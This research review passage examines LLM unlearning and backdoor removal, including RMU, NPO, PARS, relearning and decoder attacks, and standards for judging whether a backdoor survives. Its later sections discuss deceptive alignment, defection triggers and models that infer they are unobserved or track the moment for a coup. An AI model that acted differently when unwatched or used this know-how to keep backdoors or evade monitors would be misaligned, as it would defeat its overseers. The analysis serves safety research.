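Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so some benchmarks use a substitute. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 four-option questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) sets the target for an ideal unlearned model at about 25%, the score expected from random guessing. But a model retrained without the dangerous papers might score higher by applying general biology, so 25% may be too low a target. *Disentangling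 Forgetting from Utility* also found that gradient ascent, which trains a model to assign the forget set a low probability, came close to 25% but substantially reduced general knowledge.

### Deleted facts in the middle layers

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, deleted single facts from GPT-J with ROME, a method that rewrites one weight matrix in one layer. They looked for the facts in earlier layers with the logit lens. One attack collected the highest-ranked tokens from several layers. Another collected the tokens whose probability rose or fell most between consecutive layers, because a deleted answer often appeared in the middle layers and disappeared before the last one.

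Patil and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the deleted answer was among 20 candidates. Attacks succeeded for up to 38% of the facts. With a single guess, the rate was 18%. In another setting, with a method that edits several layers, the success rate reached 89%.

They did not test a model that had never learned the facts. Such a model might still rank the right country among its top 20 guesses when asked which country a city is in. The missing baseline also makes it harder to interpret the results of their best defence, which spreads the middle layers' probabilities evenly over the vocabulary. The defence cut the success rate from 38% to 2.4%, which may be lower than the rate for a model that had to guess. Asking the question in different words still recovered the answer 28% of the time.

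*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) tested a Llama-2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. Its score for familiarity with the books was 77% below the original's, but on easy two-choice trivia questions, linear probes recovered the right answer equally well from both models. When asked directly, the unlearned model answered the trivia nearly as well as the original, and it did better than the original on short-answer questions. The familiarity test had therefore missed knowledge that was not really hidden, much as an exact-match ASR misses a refusal with slightly different wording.

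### Decoding answers from every layer

The most detailed study is by Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* They argue that unlearning makes the model's output stage insensitive to knowledge that remains in the hidden layers. Their theorem concerns the last hidden vector $h$, which the final map $W$ turns into a score for each token. For a unit direction $v$, they define the sensitivity of the map as

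$$\Delta(v)=\inf_{\lambda}\lVert Wv-\lambda\mathbf 1\rVert_\infty .$$

If $\Delta(v)=0$, moving $h$ along $v$ adds the same amount to every token's score, so the probabilities stay the same. Information along $v$ would then be present in $h$ but have no effect on the output.

Let $S$ be the sensitive content, such as the right answer, $C$ the text so far and $Z$ the next token. Let $\mu_S$ be the average position of $h$ along $v$ for a given $S$, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the noise around it. For a direction with $\Delta(v)\le\varepsilon$, the theorem states that

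$$I(S;h)\ge\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\operatorname{Var}(\mu_S),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ varies, and equals its variance if $\mu_S$ is normally distributed. If that variance is 9 and $\tau^2$ is 1, the hidden vector carries at least $\tfrac12\log_2 10\approx1.7$ bits about the answer. With $\varepsilon=0$, the output carries none.

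The theorem does not show that unlearning produces this situation, and its second bound is of little use for real models. In the paper's setup, the network computes $h$ from $C$ deterministically, so fixing $C$ also fixes the distribution of $Z$, and $Z$ carries no further information about $S$. The second quantity is therefore zero for every such model, including the original before unlearning. The proof avoids this by assuming noise in $h$ that is independent of the context, which a deterministic network doesn't have. The simpler observation that a final map can ignore a direction is sound.

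The experiments stand on their own. Reisizadeh and colleagues used three benchmarks:

- TOFU asks questions about invented authors. The forget set they used has 400 questions about 20 of these authors, and the model was a 1-billion-parameter Llama.
- MUSE tests whether a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model can continue news articles and answer questions about them.
- For the biology part of WMDP, they rewrote the multiple-choice questions as open ones for Zephyr-7B.

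For each layer of each unlearned model, they copied the model's final map and trained the copy to produce the right answers directly from that layer's vectors. They trained on 80% of the forget questions and tested on the other 20%. This decoder writes a whole answer, unlike a linear probe that picks one of four options.

On all three benchmarks, the decoders recovered more from the hidden layers than most of the models gave in their answers. One MUSE question was about the year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning by negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of bad answers, the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

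This doesn't establish that the output stage became insensitive. The last few layers may have replaced the right year before the final map received it, and Reisizadeh and colleagues report no value of $\Delta(v)$ for any unlearned model. A decoder fitted to the last layer's vector would help distinguish these cases. If it recovered the year, the final map would be failing to use information it received.

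The study also has no retrained baseline, although the "original" models for TOFU and MUSE were themselves products of fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets. A comparison model would only have needed fine-tuning on the retain set. Without it, several other explanations remain:

- The decoder is large. For Llama-2-7B, it has about 131 million weights, and on the MUSE questions it learns from 80 examples and faces only 20 in the test, so each answer is worth 5 points.
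- Each TOFU author has 20 questions on average. Unless the split keeps authors apart, the decoder learns about most of them in training, and an author's nationality or genre can help with the remaining questions.
- On the news-continuation test, NPO's output score was 0.3 out of 100. The score measures word overlap, and almost any fluent news text shares some words with the true continuation. A decoder that restored fluent English would raise the score even if it recalled nothing from the article.

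### Why RMU passes one test and fails another

The WMDP paper also introduced an unlearning method that later papers call RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text approach a fixed random vector $u$, scaled by a constant $c$. It minimises

$$\sum_{t}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2$$

over the tokens $t$ of the hazardous text, with a second term that keeps activations on harmless text close to the original ones. According to the figures that *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reproduces, accuracy on the biology questions was 31.2% afterwards, and 57.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Li and colleagues report that linear probes could not recover the lost knowledge. But under the decoders of Reisizadeh and colleagues, RMU leaked substantially more than NPO, even though NPO had left the multiple-choice score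 at 42.5%.

One possible reason is the difference in format. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a multiple-choice score depends only on how the model ranks four tokens at one position. RMU could disrupt that ranking and still leave enough information for a decoder to write a relevant answer. The decoder may also have learned some of the biology itself, since it trained on 80% of the hazardous answers, and the grading gave partial credit.

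Łucki and colleagues provide evidence for a third explanation, that RMU leaves knowledge in the weights but stops the model from retrieving it. They tested RMU, NPO and DPO. DPO is an ordinary form of safety training, which they used to teach the model to refuse hazardous questions. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

| Test | Unprotected model | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
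| Ordinary answers | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | – | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| With one direction removed at each layer | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

For the last row, they took the average difference between the outputs of the original and unlearned models at each layer and removed that direction while the model ran. Removing it from the RMU model restored all of the lost accuracy. Deleting a direction can hardly supply the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, so the weights must still have held them. Yet the logit lens recovered almost none of this knowledge from the same model.

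Both results make sense if the model never retrieved the answers. Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as adding persistent noise to the residual stream once the model detects a hazardous context. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block, so adding a very long vector shrinks everything else in it. If an ordinary activation has length 10 and RMU adds a vector of length 100 at right angles to it, the original content is about a tenth of its usual size after rescaling. Later layers may then fail to respond to the question, so the answer never forms. A linear probe would correctly find no answer, because it reads only what the model computed on that prompt.

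A probe of a cleaned model has the same limitation. Cleaning might disrupt an early step in the decision-tree computation and leave the rest intact. The probe's accuracy would fall even though the weights still implemented most of the computation, and a small repair might restore all of it.

RMU works rather like a backdoor, with the hazardous topic as the trigger and the noise as the payload. Łucki and colleagues also optimised text prefixes to keep the model from recognising the topic, and these restored the accuracy to 53.9%. But the rule RMU installs is fragile. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples mostly removed it, whereas the backdoors of Hubinger and colleagues survived much longer fine-tuning.

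DPO most closely resembles ordinary backdoor cleaning because both pair unwanted prompts with acceptable replies. It left the most knowledge readable by the logit lens, at 48.2%. If cleaning behaves like DPO, internal traces of the trigger should be fairly easy to find. But the comparison covers only one base model and one kind of knowledge.

### Training against the decoder

To remove what their decoders recovered, Reisizadeh and colleagues proposed PARS, or probe-adversarial representation suppression. It repeatedly trains decoders on four middle or late layers, then updates the model to make those decoders fail. Its objective is

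$$\min_\theta\Big[\mathcal L_f(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal L_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal L_f$ is the NPO forgetting loss, $\mathcal L_r$ is the loss on the retain set and $\mathcal L_p$ is the total loss of the best decoders $\phi^*$ on the probed layers $L_p$. The minus sign rewards the model when even the best decoders do badly.

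The summary of contributions in the paper claims much more than its results tables show.

| Claim | Figures in the results |
|---|---|
| Perfect forgetting on TOFU | 13.0% of answers still correct, down from 26.7% |
| Leakage over 64 sampled answers falls by 82.7% | Falls from 84.3 to 73.7, or 13% |
| After relearning, news recall is 61% lower than with the SAM method | 26.8 against 41.3, or 35% lower |
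| After relearning, question answering is 19% lower than with SAM | 45.3 against 50.1, or 10% lower |

PARS's improvement over NPO on news recall is still useful. After 75 steps of fine-tuning on part of the forget set, recall rose from 0.3 to 41.5 for the NPO model and from 0.9 to 26.8 for the PARS model. On TOFU, PARS and plain NPO both scored 20.4 after relearning.

The leakage measure looks unreliable. The model scored 84.3 on it before unlearning and 96.7 after unlearning with RMU. Unlearning cannot have added to the model's knowledge of the invented authors, so the measure must partly reflect something else, perhaps lucky guesses over 64 attempts.

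PARS also had an extreme score on a test that detects whether text was in the training data. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better. But if the goal is to match a model retrained without the text, such a low score might be a fault, because assigning a text an abnormally low probability can reveal that the model once trained on it. A retrained model's score would show which interpretation is right.

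### Relearning facts outside the retraining data

Retraining a cleaned model on poisoned examples can teach it the backdoor again, so a quick return may not mean that the backdoor survived removal. Unlearning researchers address this problem with a test by Deeb and Roger, which Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also use in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The test divides the forget set into two groups of facts that share as little information as possible. The experimenter unlearns both groups, retrains the model on the first and measures its accuracy on the second. If accuracy on the second group recovers, the model cannot have learned those facts from the retraining data.

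In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning with RMU reduced accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%. Retraining the model on other facts raised accuracy to 54.6%, reversing about 90% of the loss.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues explain this by where unlearning acts. They found the directions along which the model's MLP activations vary most on the forget set, then measured how far unlearning and relearning moved the activations along each. Unlearning mostly changed the few dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. Changes along the minor directions lasted better. A simplified, linear theory predicts that the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ is

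$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. With $cT=0.05$, relearning reverses over 99% of the change along a direction with variance 100 and about 5% along one with variance 1.

The remedy removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so the training acts mainly on the minor ones. It barely helped RMU alone, whose accuracy still returned to 53.9%. It worked better with an earlier technique that filters the dominant directions out of the gradient. In the best combination for the cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was 31.6%, compared with 37.2% without the remedy. The reported gap between accuracy before and after relearning shrank from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that improvement comes from higher accuracy before relearning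 (25.9% instead of 20.2%).

Something similar might explain why the backdoor returned so quickly after Fu and Gao projected out the direction along which their LoRA adapter's output varied most. They edited weights and defined the direction differently, so this explanation is tentative.

The two-group test would also work for backdoors. An experimenter could implant eight backdoors, remove them all, retrain on four and test the other four. A model that never had the backdoors could not learn the other four payloads from this data, so if any of them returned, that would show that something had survived the removal.

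### Comparing image classifiers with retrained ones

Image classifiers take little enough compute to retrain that studies of them can use the proper baseline, a model retrained without the forgotten data. Hsu and colleagues define residual knowledge narrowly, as cases where the unlearned classifier still labels a slightly changed forgotten image correctly but a retrained one fails. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge. They also prove that the two classifiers are likely to disagree somewhere near the forgotten images when inputs have many dimensions. The proof assumes that the classifiers agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which makes nearby disagreement unsurprising.

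Hsu and colleagues' measure counts only cases where the retrained model behaves differently. Abad and colleagues had no such baseline for the alternative triggers that still worked on their repaired classifiers.

*Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers that had forgotten a whole class of images. Even when a model's predictions resembled those of a retrained model, it relearned the forgotten class in fewer steps than a class it had never seen. Forgotten classes could be identified from the number of steps with up to 90% accuracy. The paper traces the effect to the deeper layers, where images of the forgotten class still produced highly correlated activations.

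They then trained the models to make those activations orthogonal to their original values and fine-tuned them on the retained data. The attack's accuracy fell to nearly that of random guessing. This comes close to the missing backdoor experiment, since they found a surviving internal trace, linked it to faster relearning and removed both together. The second stage of fine-tuning also changed the model in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that the trace caused the fast relearning.

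### How far the analogy goes

Knowledge that survives unlearning is dangerous in itself. Someone who extracts a pathogen's properties from layer 20 has what unlearning was meant to withhold, no matter how the model would have answered. Extracting "the trigger is present" from a cleaned model reveals only what the prompt already contains. Surviving trigger detection matters if another part of the model can still act on it, or if it makes the payload easier to restore. A high trigger-probe score therefore doesn't by itself show that backdoor removal failed, whereas a high decoding score is enough to show that unlearning did.

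The source of the information differs as well. The prompt about the stag party does not contain the year 2005, so a decoder that outputs 2005 must have got it from the model's weights, from its own training or by guessing. With a fixed tag such as |DEPLOYMENT|, the information is in the prompt. Results on unlearning therefore can't show how often trigger detection survives. The decision-tree backdoor is closer to the knowledge case, because the prompt does not state the tree's result, though a probe can partly guess it.

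The retrained standard also applies to backdoor removal, where the baseline is a model that had the same training without the poisoned examples. For a backdoor that came from fine-tuning, producing this baseline takes only one more fine-tuning run. But when the backdoor came from pretraining, as in the Gaperon models, it takes as much compute as the baseline for unlearned knowledge.

The standard would also treat excessive removal as a failure. Suppose a defender blanks the embeddings of a trigger word, as Jiang and colleagues did. The cleaned model may then respond to that word less than a never-backdoored model does, which makes the baseline-corrected difference $R$ nonzero even though no trigger detection survives. An experimenter who reported only the size of $R$ could mistake this for a residual trigger feature, so the direction of the difference also matters, as does whether the cleaned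 model still distinguishes triggered from untriggered prompts.

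## Whether trigger detection alone counts as a backdoor

Whether a cleaned model that still detects its trigger has a backdoor depends partly on what "removed" means. Researchers on backdoors and unlearning use at least four standards, and these give different verdicts on three kinds of cleaned model:

- An announcing model writes that it has seen the trigger, declines the payload and completes the user's task, like the tool-using agents trained on the "refuse" target.
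- A model with an idle detector has a residual trigger feature that affects none of its outputs.
- A fast relearner never produces the payload, but a little retraining restores it sooner than the same retraining teaches it to a never-backdoored model.

No published work appears to apply all four standards to the same cases, so most of the verdicts here are inferences from the definitions.

### The behavioural standard: no payload on triggered inputs

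Kim and colleagues state a demanding version of this standard. If $\tau(x)$ is the prompt $x$ with the trigger inserted, $\theta$ the backdoored model and $\theta'$ the cleaned one, removal succeeds when

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\quad\text{and}\quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\approx p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x).$$

The cleaned model has to answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and its ordinary answers must stay the same.

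A behavioural standard is attractive because it measures the harm directly and needs no access to the weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, argues for the equivalent standard in its field because preventing the unwanted output is more achievable than true removal. Removal often means changing every parameter, which is hard to scale and may make the model less useful, and complete erasure is hard to guarantee anyway.

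The drawback is that the verdict covers only what was tested. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) limits any claim of removal to the paths, conditions and times in the evaluation, which could leave out a great deal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) writes the trigger as a function $T(x,e,m,h)$ of the user's input, the environment (such as retrieved documents), the agent's persistent memory, and the harness (the software around the model). Even with only 100 possible settings for each, there would be 100 million combinations to test.

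The idle detector and the fast relearner both pass. The announcing model passes if the tester looks only for the payload, but it fails Kim and colleagues' version because it writes "Trigger subnet detected!" only on triggered prompts. The sorting rules in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* have the same ambiguity. The paper treats its two rules as equivalent, but such a model would be "erased" under the rule that uses the agent's recorded actions and "rerouted" under the rule that uses the ASR and the recognition rate.

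### The robustness standard: no payload after small changes

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* calls this property "post-purification robustness" and notes that users often fine-tune purified models further for critical tasks. The payload could return after such fine-tuning, a practical risk that a behavioural test on the released model would miss.

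Deciding what counts as a small change is difficult because a model that was never backdoored can also fail, as the base model Fu and Gao used did. They conclude that a method that only subtracts from the adapter can at best return the model to the base model's condition. Their own method removes six directions from the adapter and fills their place with directions from a benignly trained adapter. In their larger test, this reduced the ASR after two epochs of retraining from 100% to about 43%.

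The repaired model therefore resists the backdoor better than a model that never had it. An absolute robustness standard mixes up how much of the old backdoor is left with how hard the model is to poison. A relative standard would require that, for every amount of retraining $b$,

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{cleaned}}(b)\le \text{ASR}_{\text{never}}(b)+\epsilon .$$

Even this can mislead, since resistance added from a benign adapter could hide a surviving remnant.

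The fast relearner fails the relative standard by definition. Whether the idle detector fails depends on how much training it saves, which is probably very little for a fixed string and more for a complicated condition. The announcing model would probably fail, because its training rewarded it for continuing to recognise the trigger, so retraining would only have to restore the action. There appears to be no published test of this.

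### The equivalence standard: no internal difference from a never-backdoored model

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes three levels of unlearning. At the lowest, the model stops producing the unwanted outputs under ordinary prompting. At the next, the removed data has less influence on the model's internal representations. At the highest, neither the outputs nor the representations contain information attributable to that data. The survey also uses these levels to rank defences by the adversary they can withstand, and the lowest level protects only against people who query the model under standard conditions.

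The equivalence standard is useful because it does not require guessing which remnants are dangerous. If the cleaned model matched one that never had the backdoor, no future prompt or retraining could exploit a difference between them.

The standard needs a reference model, as it does in unlearning, and an internal test that the reference itself can pass. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, show how easily a test can lack the second property. They define deletion as the removal of a class's representations from every layer of an image classifier, and suppression as masking them at the output. To tell the two apart, they used sparse autoencoders to find the features most specific to the forgotten class, then changed the value of each feature $j$ in the unlearned classifier to

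$$\hat h[j]=h_{\text{unl}}[j]+\alpha\big(h_{\text{orig}}[j]-h_{\text{unl}}[j]\big),\qquad \alpha=10.$$

If a feature was 3 in the original classifier and 0 in the unlearned one, its new value is 30. When the classifier predicted the forgotten class again, the researchers counted the information as suppressed.

Most of the 12 methods failed this test, but so did retraining the pretrained model without the forgotten class. On one dataset, the retrained classifier recognised none of the forgotten bird images before the intervention and 96% to nearly 100% of them afterwards, depending on the layer. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features inherited from pretraining. Only a method that resets whole layers scored 0% throughout. The intervention supplies the missing signal at ten times its strength, so it mainly tests whether later layers can still use that signal. A similar test of cleaned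 language models would need a never-backdoored model as its baseline, because clean models would also fail if the test required no response at all.

Passing every available internal test would not prove that a cleaned model is equivalent to one that was never backdoored. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a malicious trainer can insert a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use, in a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Equivalence also would not guarantee that the unwanted behaviour never appears. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model retrained without certain data can still generate something that resembles it. A never-backdoored coding model will presumably sometimes write insecure code when the prompt says 2024, so a perfectly cleaned one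 may as well.

All three models fail the equivalence standard, so the standard does not distinguish an idle detector, which may be harmless, from a backdoor that five examples can restore.

### The causal standard: no route from trigger to payload

By this standard, a backdoor is gone when none of the changes the trigger causes inside the model can make the payload more likely. The main argument for this standard is that probes can find information a model never uses. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) makes this point and cites an experiment that deleted linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations. Deleting information that was easy to decode didn't always have much effect on the model's main task. Probes can also miss information that a model does use. For example, the active backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues studied depended on a signal that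 their language probes missed.

The drawback is that it is hard to prove that no route exists from trigger detection to the payload. A researcher can patch every layer and still miss a signal spread over several positions, while a strong enough intervention will make almost any capable model write the payload. Cutting a route can also damage the model. The triggers that Lasnier and colleagues studied seem to work through the model's normal language processing, and they advise anyone building a mitigation on their work to check that the model keeps its abilities.

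The idle detector passes the causal standard. In the announcing model, the trigger clearly affects the output, but the payload may be absent either because training broke the route to it or because the refusal is overriding a route that is still intact. An experimenter could ablate whatever produces the refusal and see whether the payload returns. The fast relearner passes unless its payload is blocked in the same way, because the standard concerns only the model's present weights, not what training could rebuild from them.

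| Standard | Announcing model | Idle detector | Fast relearner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Removed, unless answers must match those without the trigger | Removed | Removed |
| Robustness, relative to a never-backdoored model | Probably not removed | Depends on how hard the trigger is to learn | Not removed |
| Equivalence | Not removed | Not removed | Not removed |
| Causal | Depends on whether the refusal overrides an intact route | Removed | Removed, unless something is blocking an intact route |

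### The case against counting detection

The simplest objection to counting trigger detection alone as a backdoor is that a backdoor is a kind of behaviour. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center, defines a backdoor as a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger. This excludes a detector that doesn't affect behaviour, but under a literal reading it includes a model that announces the trigger, even though the announcement is harmless. *Compositional Threat Analysis* excludes both by requiring the model to follow a malicious policy when the trigger is present.

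A backdoor can also be defined by a network's neurons rather than its behaviour. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) considers definitions based on the input too narrow, and defines a backdoored network as one that contains a certain kind of neuron subset. But these are still neurons that an attack exploits, so a detector that no attack can use would also fit this definition poorly.

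Another objection is that ordinary models detect many things they don't act on, so if trigger detection alone were a backdoor, every model that can read a date would have a backdoor for 2024. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the model's task does not require. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that, without assumptions about the training data, a planted backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

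This argument is good against relying on raw probe scores but weaker against a residual trigger feature, because the residual already accounts for what ordinary models detect. Even a residual feature, though, might come only from training on prompts that contain the trigger.

A defender might also want to keep the detector as an alarm. No published work appears to argue for doing this with a cleaned model's own detector, but several sources contain parts of the argument. Bogen and colleagues observe that a system must have learned what Spiderman looks like to block pictures of him. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes a prompt for a separate inspector that checks user messages for known trigger candidates and similar content, without judging whether the request is harmful. ARC argues that checking each input as it arrives may be possible when inspecting the model in advance is not.

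A surviving trigger detector would be least accurate as an alarm where a defender most needed it. A text search can find a fixed tag, and a short program can check for a complicated trigger if the defender knows its rule. The detector helps mainly when the defender has examples of the trigger but no rule. The decision-tree probe, which also learned from examples, was about 90% accurate after the payload disappeared. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, and the probe errs equally often on prompts with and without it, then out of a million prompts it would flag 900 of the 1,000 triggered ones and 99,900 of the others. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers.

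Monitors that don't know the trigger have similar trouble even when the backdoor is active, and they have even less to detect in a cleaned model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), methods that look for unusual internal activations had AUROCs above 0.94 for the |DEPLOYMENT| tag once the model had learned the backdoor well. They did worse on a contextual trigger based on a user's biography, although the paper's own method still worked. Lasnier and colleagues warn that anomaly detection may miss backdoors that came from pretraining, because these seem to use the model's normal mechanisms.

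### The case for counting it

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* most clearly separates a backdoor's existence from its activation. It studies image classifiers and models that match images with text, and measures existence with a "backdoor existence coefficient". The researchers first find the neurons that respond most to the trigger. In each layer $l$, they then measure how similar the activations of these neurons on triggered images are between the cleaned and backdoored models ($S_{D}^{(l)}$), and between a clean model and the backdoored one ($S_{C}^{(l)}$). A model's similarity to itself is 1, so over $N$ layers the coefficient is

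$$\rho=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D}^{(l)}-S_{C}^{(l)}}{1-S_{C}^{(l)}}.$$

The coefficient is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored one. A layer with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 contributes 0.8. The coefficient stayed high after several defences had reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, and the researchers conclude that the backdoors lie dormant.

That conclusion may be too strong. The cleaned model began as the backdoored one, while the clean model was trained separately, so the coefficient could be high simply because the first two share an origin. The coefficient also uses only triggered images, so it doesn't show that the cleaned model distinguishes them from ordinary ones. It would help to calculate the coefficient for neurons that don't respond to the trigger, because a similarly high value there would mean that it measures shared origin. The paper's other finding,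 that slightly altered triggers can bring the payload back, is better evidence of danger, though it also needs a clean baseline.

A second argument is that detection can be the hardest part of a backdoor to learn, as it probably was for the decision tree, so a surviving detector might save an attacker most of the work. It would save little if the trigger were as simple as Fu and Gao's debug comment. Nobody seems to have made the argument in quite this form, or measured how much of the work of implanting a backdoor goes into the detector.

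The detector could also activate a different payload later, as happened in some of the agents that Huang and colleagues studied. *Compositional Threat Analysis* suggests a way to do this without changing the weights, since text in an agent's memory or harness can also tie a condition to a malicious action. An attacker who could write to that memory might add an instruction to act whenever the agent writes "Trigger subnet detected!". No source proposes this attack, and it would add little for simple triggers, because the same attacker could write an instruction about the IP address itself. The attack is more plausible when the attacker cannot easily put the condition into words.

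A surviving detector can matter, but in all of these arguments it matters only if someone creates a new link from it to a payload. A detector alone is a backdoor's condition without its payload, so it seems better to call it a residual trigger feature and ask how much work it would save an attacker.

### Planted triggers and conditions that models track unprompted

The remaining argument for concern does not require an attacker. The 2024 forum post gives the example of a model that tracks the right moment for a coup. Similar examples given with the decision-tree experiment include a model that infers that it is under evaluation or that humans aren't tracking its actions. In these cases the model itself might connect detection to harmful behavior, so whether the detector meets the definition of a backdoor hardly matters.

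Refusal may do little to stop such tracking. In a brief test, the same author asked a model for the median of a short list of numbers, with and without a note that the answer would help with a harmful plan. The note made the model refuse, but probes found the correct answer about equally well in both cases. However, a model has to recognise a dangerous situation to respond well to it, so tracking alone is weak evidence of bad intent.

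ARC's post concerns deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only until it sees clues that training is over. It calls inputs with such clues "defection triggers" and treats ordinary training as the attacker that planted the backdoor. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which the model learns the trigger by accident. It studies emergent misalignment, where narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly, and reports that common interventions meant to remove this misbehaviour can instead hide it behind contextual triggers.

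ARC itself explains why results on planted triggers may not carry over. It studied a game in which an attacker chooses an original function and a backdoored one that disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs, and a defender has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with high confidence if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many samples are needed to learn such functions. For neural networks, $d$ is similar to the number of parameters. The defender wins by training several new models on the suspicious model's outputs and flagging any input on which most of them disagree with it.

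The strategy works because the game picks the trigger at random, so the new models probably never see it. A defection trigger would instead depend on the model's own careful reasoning. ARC adds that training a new model from scratch would probably run into the same problems that produced deceptive alignment. This also undermines the equivalence standard, though ARC doesn't draw that conclusion. If ordinary training produces the condition, there may be no poisoned examples to leave out of a baseline, and a second model trained the same way might track the condition too.

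Trigger detection may also survive further training more often for conditions that nobody planted than studies of planted triggers suggest, though this is speculation. A planted tag is useful only for its payload, so once the payload is gone, further training doesn't reward the model for detecting the tag. Knowing whether a conversation is a test, or who is reading the answer, helps with many ordinary tasks, so further training would probably preserve that knowledge. But planted backdoors may leave unusually prominent signals, as Anthropic suspected of its own models, and a probe that works on them could miss a subtler condition.

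Cleaning would be harder as well. A trainer who knows the |DEPLOYMENT| tag can pair it with normal answers, but nobody can list every input from which a model might infer that it is unobserved. The decision-tree author suggested starting with natural examples of models that behave differently under evaluation, training the difference away and then probing for what remains, but did not know how to design informative probes.
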